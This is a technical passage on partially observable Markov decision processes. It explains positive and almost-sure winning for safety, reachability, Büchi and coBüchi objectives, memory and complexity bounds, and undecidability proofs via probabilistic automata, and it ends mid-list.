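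For some strategies, whether they win a Büchi objective almost surely depends on the exact transition probabilities, even though the existence of a winning strategy does not. Baier and colleagues give an example in which a blind agent plays in rounds and chooses their lengths k₁, k₂ and so on. The model has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and the agent wins almost surely exactly when

∏ᵢ (1 − λ^kᵢ) = 0.

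If every round has length 1, the agent wins for every λ. If it instead plays two rounds of length 1, then four of length 2, eight of length 3, and so on, the product is 0 only if λ is at least 1/2, so a small error in λ can turn this strategy from winning to losing. A belief-based strategy does not have this weakness, because it produces a finite Markov chain on pairs, and whether that chain almost surely visits targets infinitely often depends only on which transitions are possible.

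Belief-based strategies are no longer sufficient for coBüchi objectives. Chatterjee and colleagues give a POMDP in which a finite-memory strategy wins almost surely but no belief-based strategy does, even a randomized one.

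## Winning with positive probability

To win with positive probability, the agent can pick one state in the belief support and play as if it were there, whereas an almost-sure winning strategy must work from every state in the support, because any of them may be the true one. For reachability, the problem therefore reduces to finding a path in a graph. For safety and coBüchi objectives, the agent also needs a state from which it can stay safe forever, and finding one requires the winning region W from the safety algorithm.

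### Positive reachability

Draw a graph whose nodes are the states of the POMDP, with an edge from q to q′ if some action can lead from q to q′. Suppose a path of k edges leads from a possible starting state q₀ to a target. An agent that picks every action uniformly at random, ignoring its observations, follows this path with probability at least

b(q₀) · (β/m)ᵏ,

where b is the starting belief, β is the smallest positive transition probability and m is the number of actions. If the graph has no such path, no strategy can reach a target.

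Random play needs no memory, but a deterministic strategy may have to count its steps. For example, an agent may have to open a lock that has a four-digit code, gives no feedback, and jams permanently after a wrong digit. The agent knows the code because it knows the model. It opens the lock with probability 1/10,000 if it presses digits at random, and with certainty if it counts its presses. Without randomness or memory, it presses the same digit every time and fails unless all four digits are equal. Chatterjee and colleagues show in their 2009 paper that memory linear in the number of states is always enough for a deterministic strategy, and sometimes necessary.

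The proof that the problem is NLOGSPACE-complete uses the same graph. A nondeterministic machine can guess the path one state at a time, storing only the current state and the number of steps so far. Conversely, every graph can be treated as a POMDP with a single action that follows a random edge, so the problem is as hard as path search.

The 2013 summary by Chatterjee and colleagues instead lists the problem as complete for polynomial time, a classification that also appears in *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012). The 2012 theorem covers both POMDPs and games against a fully informed opponent. The harder class is plausible for these games because the existence of a path is not enough when the opponent can steer away from it. A POMDP has no opponent, so the path-search proof applies.

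### The four-state example

Random play does not always work for safety objectives. Reaching a target takes finitely many steps, but staying safe may require the right action at every step. If random play has a fixed chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it eventually fails with probability 1.

The belief-support MDP gives wrong answers too. Chatterjee and colleagues show this in the 2009 paper with a POMDP that has four states and only one action:

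- State 0, the start, leads to state 1 or state 2.
- State 1 either stays put or leads to state 3.
- State 2 always stays put.
- State 3 is bad and absorbing.

States 0, 1 and 2 look alike, and state 3 is visible. If every random choice has probability 1/2, the process moves to state 2 with probability 1/2 and is then safe forever, so state 0 is positive winning.

In the belief-support MDP, {0} leads to {1, 2}, which leads either back to {1, 2} or to {3}. The probability of moving to {3} is the same at every step, so the process reaches {3} with probability 1, and the method reports that {0} is losing. In the POMDP, each safe step makes it more likely that the state is 2, and the risk shrinks:

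| Safe steps since leaving state 0 | Probability that the state is 2 | Chance of failing at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 89% | 5.6% |
| 11 | 99.9% | 0.05% |

The total probability of ever failing is 1/2, so the agent wins with positive probability, but this win is missed if we analyse only the support MDP. The example differs from the earlier one with s₁, s₂ and t only in state 0 and in that t is now bad. In the earlier example, analysing the support MDP gives the opposite error, a win that the agent does not have.

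### Guessing a secure state

Call a state q secure if the support {q} belongs to W, meaning that an agent that knows it is in q can stay safe forever. In the four-state example, only state 2 is secure. Positive safety holds exactly when a path through safe states, possibly of length zero, leads from a possible starting state to a secure state. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this in the 2009 paper, and *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* (Gripon and Serre, 2009) gives a separate proof.

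If there is such a path, the agent plays the actions along it and then guesses that it has reached the secure state g. It replaces its belief support with {g} and from then on plays the safe strategy for the support it is tracking. If the guess is right, the tracked support always contains the true state, and the agent stays safe. For a path of k steps from q₀, the guess is right with probability at least b(q₀) · βᵏ. If the guess is wrong, the agent may receive an observation that is inconsistent with the tracked support. The support then becomes empty, and the agent can play any action from that point.

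Gripon and Serre describe this strategy as a bet, but let the agent play at random until it bets. In their example, the agent cannot distinguish the starting state from two secure states, t and t′, so it never learns whether it has reached either. It picks its first action at random, bets that it is in t, and then plays the action that is safe there. It wins with probability 1/4.

For the converse, suppose no path through safe states leads to a secure state. Then, as long as the agent has not failed, the true state q is not secure. Even an agent that knew q would reach a bad state within 2ⁿ − 1 steps with probability at least

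ε = β^(2ⁿ − 1),

where n is the number of states. This is the bound from the safety section, and it holds for every strategy, including whatever the agent does next. Each block of 2ⁿ − 1 steps thus carries a risk of at least ε, whatever has happened before. The probability of surviving k blocks is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 0, so every strategy fails with probability 1.

The 2009 proof uses blocks of n steps and a risk of βⁿ per block, but n steps can be too few. A smaller example, similar to a construction in the same paper, shows why. From a visible state s, every action leads with probability 1/3 into each of three loops, which have 2, 3 and 5 states. All loop states look alike. The agent has one action for each loop, which leads to Bad only from the last state of that loop. In all other cases, the process moves one state along its loop or returns to s, with probability 1/2 each.

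During the first 29 steps in a loop, the agent can always find a safe action, because at least one of the three loops would not yet be at its last state. At step 30 all three would be at their last states, so every action is risky. The POMDP has 12 states, but a careful agent cannot fail until its 31st step after leaving s. Belly and colleagues prove the bound with 2ⁿ − 1, and Gripon and Serre also count over 2ⁿ moves. The theorem still holds, because its proof needs only some fixed block length with a fixed positive risk.

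The loops also show that a negative answer may mean little in practice. No state is secure, so every strategy eventually fails with probability 1, but a careful agent leaves s about 1.6 billion times on average before it fails.

### The algorithm and the memory it needs

The algorithm for positive safety has three steps:

1. Compute W with the safety algorithm.
2. Collect the secure states. Because every nonempty subset of a winning support is winning, these are exactly the states that appear in some support in W.
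3. Search backward from the secure states through safe states. The agent can win if the search finds a possible starting state.

Only the first step takes exponential time. In the door example without listening, W contains {L} and {R} but not {L, R}. Both L and R are therefore secure, so the agent can guess either one and open the opposite door.

The winning strategy is finite-memory but not always belief-based, since the support it tracks may be smaller than the actual belief support. Suppose two states, p and q, look the same to the agent and alternate at every step. Action a is safe in p and action b is safe in q. The wrong action leads to Bad with probability 1/2; otherwise the alternation continues. The agent starts in p or q with probability 1/2 each.

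Until the agent reaches Bad, its real support is {p, q}, because surviving a step rules out neither state. A belief-based strategy must therefore play a with the same probability at every step. The risk of reaching Bad over any two steps is at least 43% whatever that probability is, so the strategy fails with probability 1. An agent that guesses p and alternates between a and b stays safe forever if its guess is right, which happens with probability 1/2.

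Belly and colleagues extend the argument to an agent that wants to avoid, with positive probability, certain belief supports rather than certain states. For instance, the agent might want never to learn the exact state. It can no longer discard its real support, because that support determines whether it has failed. Their algorithm therefore tracks both the real support and a guessed support inside it. The guess determines which observations can follow, and each observation updates both sets. There are at most 4ⁿ such pairs, so the algorithm still runs in exponential time.

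### Positive coBüchi objectives

A coBüchi objective allows finitely many visits to bad states, so the path to a secure state may pass through bad states. The only change to the algorithm is that the backward search now uses the whole state graph. If state 0 in the four-state example is also bad, positive safety fails immediately, but the agent still meets the coBüchi objective with probability 1/2, because a run that ends in state 2 visits state 0 only once.

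If a secure state is reachable, the agent wins by guessing, as before. Conversely, suppose a strategy meets the coBüchi objective with positive probability. Every successful run has a step after which no bad state occurs. There are countably many possible steps, so for some m, the probability of seeing no bad state after step m is positive. From some state the process can be in after step m, the rest of the strategy therefore meets the safety objective with positive probability. By the safety result, a secure state is reachable from that state.

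The argument works because a coBüchi run eventually becomes a safe run. A Büchi run has no such final phase, and positive winning for Büchi objectives is undecidable.

### What a positive guarantee is worth

A positive answer means that failure is not certain, but the probability of failure may still be close to 1. With 20 states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, a path can have up to 19 steps, so the general lower bound on the probability of success from a known start is 10⁻¹⁹. The real probability may be much higher, but the qualitative algorithm does not compute it.

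An algorithm can approximate the best probability of winning in every POMDP for safety objectives, but no algorithm can do so for reachability, and therefore none can for coBüchi. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that exponential time is enough for this approximation if every visit to a state has a positive chance of revealing that state.

When the agent knows its exact belief, guessing gives a lower bound on its probability of winning. If the current support contains a smaller winning support S, the agent can play as if the true state were in S and win with probability at least b(S), the total belief in the states of S. In version B of the door example, the belief in L after a first hint of "left" is 0.85, so opening the right door reaches Exit with at least that probability.

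Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, build a planner on this bound for requirements in linear temporal logic, which they translate into Büchi objectives. They choose the support with the largest b(S) among those that are almost surely winning for the Büchi objective. Adding the beliefs of several winning supports would be wrong, because the supports may need different strategies. If the agent doesn't listen, {L} and {R} each have belief 1/2, but it can act on only one guess, so its chance of winning is 1/2, not 1.

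Waiting before guessing can help. In one example, the only winning support has belief 0.1, so guessing immediately guarantees a winning probability of no more than 0.1. One more action raises the belief to 0.73. The planner therefore compares guessing now with exploring further.

The resulting figures can be well below the best achievable probability. On a 50 × 50 grid with traps to avoid, the planner achieved 0.334 for reaching a goal and 0.530 for visiting the same goal infinitely often. Every run that meets the second requirement also meets the first, so 0.334 is at least 0.19 below the best achievable probability for the first. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger model that the first requirement produces, which needs more simulations and a deeper search.

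## Why exponential time and memory are needed

Apart from the path search for positive reachability, the algorithms described so far take exponential time, because a POMDP can have exponentially many belief supports. The problems they solve are EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them. Winning strategies can also need exponential memory, which requires a separate proof.

### A tape that the agent must remember

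The proof that exponential time is needed uses alternating Turing machines, which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied in 1981. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and its possible next moves depend on its control state and the symbol under its head. In an alternating machine, every control state is either an "or" state or an "and" state. The machine accepts from an "or" state if at least one possible move leads to acceptance, and from an "and" state if all of them do. Deciding whether such a machine accepts an input is EXPTIME-complete if the tape's length is polynomial in the length of the input.

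In their 2007 paper on games, Chatterjee and colleagues work out in full a reduction that goes back to Reif. The agent picks the machine's moves in "or" states, an opponent picks them in "and" states, and the agent wins if the machine accepts. The tape has far too many possible contents to give each its own game state. With 100 cells and three symbols, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 · 10⁴⁷.

The game therefore leaves the tape to the agent's memory and checks a single cell. At the start, the opponent secretly picks a cell. The game state stores the number of this cell and its current symbol, which have only 300 combinations for 100 cells. The agent sees the control state and the head position, but not the checked cell or its symbol. The machine then alternates between two kinds of turn:

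1. In an "or" state, the agent's action consists of a move and a symbol. The move specifies which symbol the head is reading now, and the extra symbol is the one it will read next.
2. In an "and" state, the agent passes, and the opponent picks a move that fits the symbol the agent has just named. The agent sees this move.

If the agent names the wrong symbol for the checked cell, the game enters an absorbing losing state. The agent knows the input and sees every move, so it can always work out the right symbol, but only by keeping track of the whole tape. As long as it makes no mistake, its belief support contains one state for each cell, which includes the cell's current symbol, so the support encodes the whole tape.

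### Replacing the opponent with chance

Chatterjee and colleagues obtain a POMDP by replacing the opponent in their 2009 paper with uniform random choices. On a tape with 100 cells, the agent's first wrong symbol then leads to the losing state with probability at least 1%, which is enough to rule out winning almost surely.

If the machine accepts, the agent has a strategy that wins against every opponent, and therefore for every outcome of the random choices. If the machine rejects, then against every deterministic strategy some finite sequence of opponent choices makes the agent lose. In a POMDP with n states, each of these choices occurs at random with probability at least 1/n, so a sequence of m choices occurs with probability at least (1/n)ᵐ, and the agent loses with positive probability. Randomizing does not help, since a randomized strategy is a mixture of deterministic ones.

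This argument needs the losing sequence to be finite. Suppose an "and" state could lead either to acceptance or back to itself through a loop. An opponent could stay in the loop forever, but random choices would eventually leave it with probability 1, so the agent would win the POMDP although the machine does not accept. Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out by giving the machine a step counter. The machine has at most exponentially many configurations, so if it accepts, it can do so within an exponential number of steps. A counter that fits on the tape can count that many steps, and the machine rejects when the counter runs out.

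Almost-sure reachability is therefore EXPTIME-hard, and so are almost-sure Büchi objectives, which generalize it. Almost-sure safety is also EXPTIME-hard, by a reduction to the same POMDP. If the agent makes no mistakes, the machine always reaches acceptance or rejection, so the agent can almost surely avoid losing if and only if the machine accepts.

### The restart for positive safety

Positive safety needs a further change, because lucky random moves can lead to acceptance even when the machine rejects its input. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore restart the process whenever it reaches acceptance. If the machine accepts, the agent repeats its winning strategy forever and never loses. If the machine rejects, each attempt should carry at least some fixed risk of losing, so the agent would eventually lose with probability 1.

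The second half of this argument does not cover an agent that never finishes an attempt. The agent can name a wrong symbol for one cell of the step counter. If it survives, it knows that this cell is not the checked one and can misreport it for the rest of the attempt. If only the counter would have stopped the machine, the agent can then keep the simulation running forever and stay safe with positive probability, even though the machine rejects.

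More frequent restarts solve this problem. At each step from a state that is not losing, the process now returns to the start with probability 1/2, and the agent observes the return. If the machine rejects, new attempts keep beginning whatever the agent does, and each has at least a fixed positive probability of ending in a loss, by the bound from the safety section. The agent therefore eventually loses with probability 1. If the machine accepts, the agent can win by restarting its winning strategy after each return. Asadi and colleagues use resets of this kind in their hardness proof, adapted from one by Belly and colleagues. Positive safety is thus EXPTIME-hard, and so is positive coBüchi, which includes it as a special case.

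### Counting through hidden loops

The time bound does not determine how much memory a strategy needs. If polynomial memory were always enough, an algorithm could guess a strategy and check it in polynomial time, so the problem would be in NP. That would not contradict the time bound, because nobody has proved that NP is smaller than EXPTIME. The 2009 paper proves a lower bound on memory directly, using loops whose lengths are prime numbers.

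An example POMDP has five loops with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 states, 28 in total. The first step leads from the start to the first state of a random loop, whatever the agent does. After that, the agent has two actions and receives no information. "Tick" moves the process one state along its loop. "Finish" leads to the target from the last state of any loop and to a dead end from every other state.

After t steps, the process is at the last state of its loop exactly when the loop's length divides t. The agent doesn't know which loop it is in, so it can safely finish only when t is a multiple of all five lengths. The first such number is 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 = 2,310. At any other time, finishing fails with probability at least 1/5, because at least one loop is not at its last state.

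If a strategy has fewer than 2,310 memory states, some memory state must occur twice between steps 1 and 2,310 while the agent ticks, and the memory then repeats the same cycle. Every memory state the agent ever uses in the loops has therefore occurred before step 2,310. To reach the target, the agent must give "finish" a positive probability in one of these states. It then risks finishing too early, so its probability of winning is less than 1.

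This argument covers randomized strategies, because it depends only on whether the probability of finishing is zero. Random choice could replace memory in the earlier example with a locked door and a sticking door because pulling the wrong door did no harm, but here a single wrong "finish" is fatal.

The belief support contains one state from each loop, and these states run through exactly 2,310 combinations. In this POMDP, no strategy can get by with less information than the support provides. The numbers grow quickly as loops are added:

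| Loops | States in the loops | Memory states needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 28 | 2,310 |
| 7 | 58 | 510,510 |
| 10 | 129 | 6,469,693,230 |

For s loop states, the logarithm of the memory grows roughly like √(s ln s). The memory therefore grows faster than any polynomial in s, but stays well below the upper bound of 2ˢ given by the number of subsets.

Adding a "reset" action to the three-loop example from the previous section gives the bound for safety. Reset returns to the visible state s from the last state of a loop and leads to Bad from anywhere else. The agent can stay safe forever by choosing safe loop actions for 29 steps and resetting at step 30. With fewer than 30 memory states, it has at least a fixed positive chance of reaching Bad each time it leaves s. Since it keeps returning to s until it fails, it fails with probability 1. Even positive safety can therefore require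 exponential memory.

### Memory bounds for each objective

Chatterjee and colleagues give matching upper and lower bounds for every case in which a bound exists. Deterministic and randomized strategies have the same bounds except for positive reachability:

| Objective | Memory for almost-sure winning | Memory for positive winning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Exponential | Exponential |
| Reachability | Exponential | Linear if deterministic, none if randomized |
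| Büchi | Exponential | No bound |
| coBüchi | No bound | Exponential |
| Parity | No bound | No bound |

The entries without a bound are the undecidable cases. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient amount of memory from the POMDP, it could decide the question by testing all strategies up to that size. By contrast, if the agent sees the state, deterministic memoryless strategies are enough for every entry in the table.

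### Deterministic and randomized strategies

When memory is unrestricted, deterministic strategies can win wherever randomized ones can. Gimbert (2009) proved this for every objective, including under partial observation, in *Randomized Strategies are Useless in Markov Decision Processes*. In *Randomness for Free*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010) give a proof that moves all of the agent's coin tosses to the start.

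Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and a randomized strategy σ. Before the run begins, draw a number xₙ between 0 and 1 for each step n. At step n, play a if xₙ is at most the probability that σ gives to a after the current history, and play b otherwise. Each sequence x of draws thus defines a deterministic strategy σₓ, and

P(σ wins) = average over x of P(σₓ wins).

Some σₓ must win with at least the average probability. If σ wins almost surely, that average is 1, so σₓ wins almost surely for almost every x. If σ wins with positive probability, so does at least one σₓ.

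The proof relies on a POMDP having no opponent. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a game in which an opponent repeatedly picks one of two states that look alike, and the agent must choose the matching action. An opponent who knows the agent's deterministic strategy can always pick the state that the agent's next action doesn't match, but an agent that chooses at random eventually matches with probability 1. In a POMDP, the transition probabilities do not depend on the agent's strategy.

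An agent that can't randomize its actions may have to remember more than the belief support, as with the locked and sticking doors. In *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) show what else a deterministic strategy can track in a reachability problem, using a construction for games that also covers POMDPs.

Besides the support, the agent keeps a set of states for which its recent actions have not yet provided a path to the target. In the door example, this set initially contains both possibilities, "left sticks" and "right sticks". Pulling the left door removes the first, and pulling the right door removes the second. When the set is empty, the agent refills it from the current support. Each state is outside the support, in the support only, or in both sets, so a POMDP with n states requires at most 3ⁿ memory states. The memory is still exponential, but the agent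 no longer needs random choices.

### Smaller strategies in particular models

The lower bounds are for the worst case, and many POMDPs have much smaller winning strategies. In version A of the original door example, three memory states were enough until the agent opened a door. Even the loop example becomes easy after small changes. If the 28 states form loops of lengths 4, 4, 4, 8 and 8, the agent only needs to count to 8. If the lengths stay prime but the agent can see which loop it is in, 11 memory states are enough. A solver can therefore look for a small strategy first, although even deciding whether any memoryless strategy wins almost surely is NP-complete.

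## Why almost-sure coBüchi and positive Büchi are undecidable

The algorithms so far use only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. This is not enough for almost-sure coBüchi and positive Büchi objectives, because an agent may win by making mistakes that become rarer over an infinite run, and whether they become rare enough can depend on the exact probabilities.

### Waiting longer in every round

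Belly and colleagues give an example with five states, here called Start, Early, Ready, Good and Bad:

- Start leads to Early or Ready with probability 1/2 each, and the agent receives a signal that is the same in both cases.
- In Early and Ready, the agent can wait or act.
- Waiting may lead back to Start, which is visible, with the same probability from either state. Otherwise the agent receives the same signal again. Ready then stays Ready, and Early becomes Ready with probability 1/2.
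- Acting leads from Ready to Good and from Early to Bad. Both lead back to Start.

The agent must visit Good infinitely often and Bad only finitely often. This is a parity objective in which Good has priority 2, Bad has priority 3 and all other states have priority 1.

After n signals in a row, the state is still Early with probability 1/2ⁿ. The agent can therefore play in rounds. In round n it waits until it has received n signals in a row, which happens eventually with probability 1, and then acts. It errs in that round with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the expected number of errors over the whole infinite run is

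1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

Since the expected number of errors is finite, the agent errs only finitely often with probability 1. It visits Good in all other rounds, so it wins almost surely. The probability that it makes no errors is about 29% over the whole run, 94% from round 5 on, and 99.8% from round 10 on.

No finite-memory strategy wins. Under such a strategy, the pairs of state and memory state form a finite Markov chain, which must keep returning to Good for the strategy to win. On a path from Start to Good that the chain can repeat forever, the hidden state could instead have stayed Early for the whole wait. The agent would then have received the same signals, updated its memory in the same way and acted at the same moment, and the process would have moved to Bad. The chain therefore has a fixed positive probability of visiting Bad each time it returns to the start of this path, so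 it visits Bad infinitely often.

Version B of the door example behaves similarly if Exit and Bad both lead back to the start and the hazard is again behind a random door. The objective is to visit Exit infinitely often and Bad only finitely often. If the agent waits for a lead of n hints in round n, it visits Bad 0.19 times on average over the whole run, so it wins almost surely. If the hints were correct with probability 0.5 instead of 0.85, every opening would lead to Bad with probability 1/2, and no strategy could win. Both models have the same possible transitions, so an algorithm that uses only those transitions must give the same answer for both and is wrong on one of them.

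### Probabilistic Büchi automata

The objective in these examples combines a Büchi condition with a coBüchi condition. A Büchi objective alone can lead to the same difficulty, even if the agent has no observations.

Baier and colleagues study this case as probabilistic Büchi automata. Such an automaton is a blind POMDP with a Büchi objective. Its actions are called letters, so a deterministic strategy is an infinite word. The automaton accepts a word if the run visits target states infinitely often with positive probability. It therefore accepts at least one word exactly when some deterministic strategy is positive winning.

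Their main example, P(λ), has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. It has a starting state q, which is the only target, a second state r and a dead end. The letters work as follows:

- Letter a moves the process from q to r with probability 1 − λ and otherwise leaves it in q. In r it has no effect.
- Letter b leads from r back to q, but from q to the dead end.

To keep returning to q, the agent must use b infinitely often, but each b is fatal if the process has not yet moved to r. Suppose the word consists of blocks, where block i has kᵢ letters a followed by one b. The process is still in q at the end of the block's a's with probability λ^kᵢ. The run survives forever with probability

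∏ᵢ (1 − λ^kᵢ),

and P(λ) accepts the word exactly when this product is positive.

An infinite product of this form is positive exactly when the sum of the failure probabilities, Σᵢ λ^kᵢ, is finite. This is because −ln(1 − x) lies between x and 2x for x up to 1/2, so the logarithm of the product is finite exactly when the sum is. If the block lengths never exceed K, every block fails with probability at least λ^K and the product is 0. The agent therefore needs blocks of unbounded length, which a finite-memory strategy cannot produce reliably. Block lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on work for every λ. For λ = 1/2 they give a survival probability of 29%, the same product as in the previous example.

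Other words work only for some values of λ. As in the earlier Büchi example with rounds, take two blocks of length 1, four of length 2, and in general 2ʲ blocks of length j. The sum of the failure probabilities is

Σⱼ 2ʲ · λʲ = Σⱼ (2λ)ʲ,

a geometric series that is finite exactly when λ is below 1/2. The survival probability falls quickly as λ approaches that value:

| λ | Sum of failure probabilities | Survival probability |
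|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.4% |
| 0.49 | 49 | 3 · 10⁻²² |
| 0.5 | infinite | 0 |

Positive winning requires only a probability above 0, so 3 · 10⁻²² is enough. Using nʲ blocks of length j instead of 2ʲ changes the critical value from 1/2 to 1/n.

### Comparing two probabilities

The value of λ determines which words P(λ) accepts, but not whether it accepts any, since it always accepts a word whose blocks have lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on. Baier and colleagues therefore add a condition that prevents the agent from making its blocks too long, so that the existence of a winning strategy depends on the probabilities.

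Say that a block stalls if all of its a's leave the process in q. P(λ) goes to the dead end after the first stalled block. A companion automaton, P̃(λ), continues after a stalled block and visits a target state each time one occurs. Stalls in different blocks are independent. If the sum of their probabilities is infinite, infinitely many blocks stall with probability 1, and if the sum is finite, only finitely many do. P̃(λ) therefore accepts a word of this form exactly when

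∏ᵢ (1 − λ^kᵢ) = 0.

This is the winning condition from the earlier Büchi example.

Now let P(λ) and P̃(η) read the same word in parallel, with independent random choices. The agent has to choose block lengths for which Σᵢ λ^kᵢ is finite and Σᵢ η^kᵢ is infinite. This is possible exactly when λ < η:

- If λ < η, the agent uses 1/ηʲ blocks of length j, rounded up. For each j, these blocks add at least 1 to the sum for η, so that sum is infinite. They add at most (λ/η)ʲ + λʲ to the sum for λ, which stays finite.
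- If λ ≥ η, the sum for λ is at least as large as the sum for η, so it cannot be finite while the other is infinite.

The parallel pair is itself a probabilistic Büchi automaton. Because the random choices are independent, the probability that both automata succeed is the product of their success probabilities, which is positive exactly when both factors are positive. To express the success of both as a single Büchi objective, the combined automaton waits for a target of P(λ), then for a target of P̃(η), then visits its own target once and starts again.

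Whether a positive winning strategy exists thus depends on which of two transition probabilities is larger. Two given numbers are easy to compare, but replacing one of them with a quantity that no algorithm can estimate makes the problem undecidable.

### A gap that no algorithm can detect

That quantity comes from probabilistic finite automata, which read a finite word and accept it if they end in an accepting state. Baier and colleagues start from a result they credit to Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003). For any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm can always tell whether a given automaton accepts some word with probability above 1 − ε or accepts every word with probability at most ε, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold.

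*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) gives a readable proof based on work by Condon and Lipton from 1989. The proof uses counter machines, which are programs with finitely many control states and two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. Counter machines can simulate every computer program, so no algorithm can decide whether a given counter machine halts.

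For each counter machine, the proof constructs a probabilistic finite automaton. The input word lists a supposed halting computation step by step, with each counter value written as a row of identical letters. The automaton can check the format, the control states, and the start and end of the computation. It cannot check exactly whether the counter values match from one step to the next, because that would require unlimited memory, so it uses coin flips instead.

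Suppose the automaton has to compare a row of i letters with a row of j letters. It flips four fair coins:

- One "different" coin is flipped twice for every letter in the first row, and the other twice for every letter in the second row.
- Both "same" coins are flipped once for every letter in either row.

A coin is lucky if it always lands heads. The automaton answers "different" if only "different" coins are lucky, "same" if only "same" coins are lucky, and otherwise gives no answer. If i = j, every coin is flipped 2i times, so the two answers are equally likely. If i ≠ j, the "different" coin for the shorter row is flipped fewer than i + j times, which makes it more likely to be lucky than either "same" coin. To increase this advantage, the automaton also tracks i − j modulo 12 and answers "different" if the remainder isn't 0. If the remainder is 0 but i ≠ j, then i and j differ by at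 least 12, so "different" is at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as "same".

The automaton confirms a computation if every comparison gives "same", and refutes it if every comparison gives "different". A correct computation is equally likely to be confirmed or refuted, but an incorrect one is at least 2,048 times as likely to be refuted. The word can contain many computations in sequence. The automaton accepts at the first confirmation, and rejects if it reaches ten refutations or the end of the word first.

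If the machine halts, the automaton accepts with probability above 99% a word that repeats the machine's correct computation often enough, because the probability of ten refutations before the first confirmation is 1/2¹⁰. If the machine does not halt, every computation in the word is incorrect, and the automaton accepts with probability below 1%. Other choices of 10 and 12 make the gap between these probabilities as wide as desired.

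Most comparisons are inconclusive, so the word must be extremely long. Rote estimates that a computation with m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions, which is 8 · 10⁶⁰ for ten steps. No algorithm can compute a bound on the word's length from the automaton, because we could use such a bound to decide whether the machine halts.

### The reduction to positive Büchi

Let R be a probabilistic finite automaton with this gap, for some ε below 1/2. Baier and colleagues build two probabilistic Büchi automata, P₁ and P₂, that accept a common infinite word exactly when R accepts some finite word with probability above 1 − ε.

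The infinite word consists of blocks, each containing a sequence of attempts. An attempt is a finite word for R followed by a letter that marks its end. A different letter marks the end of each block.

P₁ plays the part of P(λ). It runs R on each attempt and goes to the dead end if a block finishes without a successful attempt. If block j contains the attempts w₁, …, w_k, it fails with probability

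∏ᵢ (1 − P(R accepts wᵢ)).

P₁ accepts the infinite word exactly when there is a positive probability that no block fails.

P₂ plays the part of P̃(1 − ε). It ignores the content of the attempts and only counts them. If block j contains kⱼ attempts, P₂ accepts exactly when

∏ⱼ (1 − (1 − ε)^kⱼ) = 0.

Putting many attempts into each block helps the agent satisfy P₁, but P₂ limits how fast the number of attempts can grow. Under this limit, the agent can win if its attempts succeed with probability above 1 − ε, but must fail if they succeed with probability at most ε.

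Suppose first that R accepts every word with probability at most ε. Then block j fails in P₁ with probability at least (1 − ε)^kⱼ, whatever the attempts are. The probability that no block fails is therefore at most

∏ⱼ (1 − (1 − ε)^kⱼ).

If P₂ accepts, this product is 0, so P₁ rejects. No word satisfies both.

Now suppose that R accepts some word w with probability above 1 − ε. The agent uses w in every attempt, with two blocks of one attempt, four of two, eight of three, and so on. Each block with k attempts fails in P₁ with probability below εᵏ. Since ε is below 1/2, the calculation for P(λ) shows that all blocks succeed with positive probability, so P₁ accepts. Since 1 − ε is above 1/2, the product for P₂ is 0, so P₂ also accepts.

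Running P₁ and P₂ in parallel gives one probabilistic Büchi automaton that accepts some word if and only if the second case holds. An algorithm for positive Büchi objectives would therefore solve the gap problem, which is impossible, so positive Büchi objectives are undecidable even for a blind agent.

The construction does not extend to almost-sure Büchi objectives, which are decidable. P̃(λ) accepts every word with probability 0 or 1, so its condition also works when the agent must win almost surely. But P(λ) can fail in its first block, so no word satisfies its objective with probability 1.

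### From positive Büchi to almost-sure coBüchi

If a probabilistic Büchi automaton rejects an infinite word, its run on that word visits target states infinitely often with probability 0. The run then visits them only finitely often with probability 1, so the word almost surely wins the coBüchi objective that treats the target states as bad. Some word wins this coBüchi objective almost surely exactly when the automaton does not accept every word.

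The remaining step is to show that no algorithm can decide whether an automaton accepts every word. Baier and colleagues prove that an algorithm can turn any probabilistic Büchi automaton P into another, P′, that accepts exactly the words P rejects. If almost-sure coBüchi were decidable, an algorithm could build P′ and check whether some word wins the coBüchi objective almost surely in P′. The words that do so are exactly the ones P′ rejects, which are the ones P accepts, so the algorithm would decide whether P accepts at least one word.

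Negating P's acceptance condition does not always give its complement, because P may accept a word with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Baier and colleagues therefore first convert P into an automaton with a more general acceptance condition that accepts each word with probability either 0 or 1. If P has n states, the new automaton tracks up to n sample runs of P at once. It merges runs that meet, and starts a new one when P could be in a target state that no current sample run occupies. Negating the new automaton's acceptance condition gives the complement, which they convert back into a probabilistic Büchi automaton. The result can be exponentially larger than P, but the undecidability proof only requires it to be computable.

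These proofs concern deterministic strategies, since a word fixes every action in advance. They extend to randomized strategies by the earlier result from *Randomized Strategies are Useless in Markov Decision Processes*. Chatterjee and colleagues state both undecidability results for randomized strategies and add that the results hold even if the agent can see when it visits a target or bad state. Both questions are also undecidable for parity objectives, which are more general.

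### Limit-sure reachability

For a blind agent, the limit-sure reachability question is called the value 1 problem, and Gimbert and Oualhadj (2010) proved that it is undecidable. The proof again uses many attempts to turn a small difference in probability into a decisive one.

The starting point is the question whether a probabilistic finite automaton A accepts some word with probability above 1/2, which Nasu and Honda proved undecidable in 1969. From A, one builds a POMDP in which the agent plays in rounds. In each round it chooses a number of words for A. Rote describes a particularly simple rule for what happens at the end of a round:

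- If A has accepted every word in the round, the process moves to the target.
- If A has rejected every word, the process moves to a dead end.
- Otherwise a new round begins.

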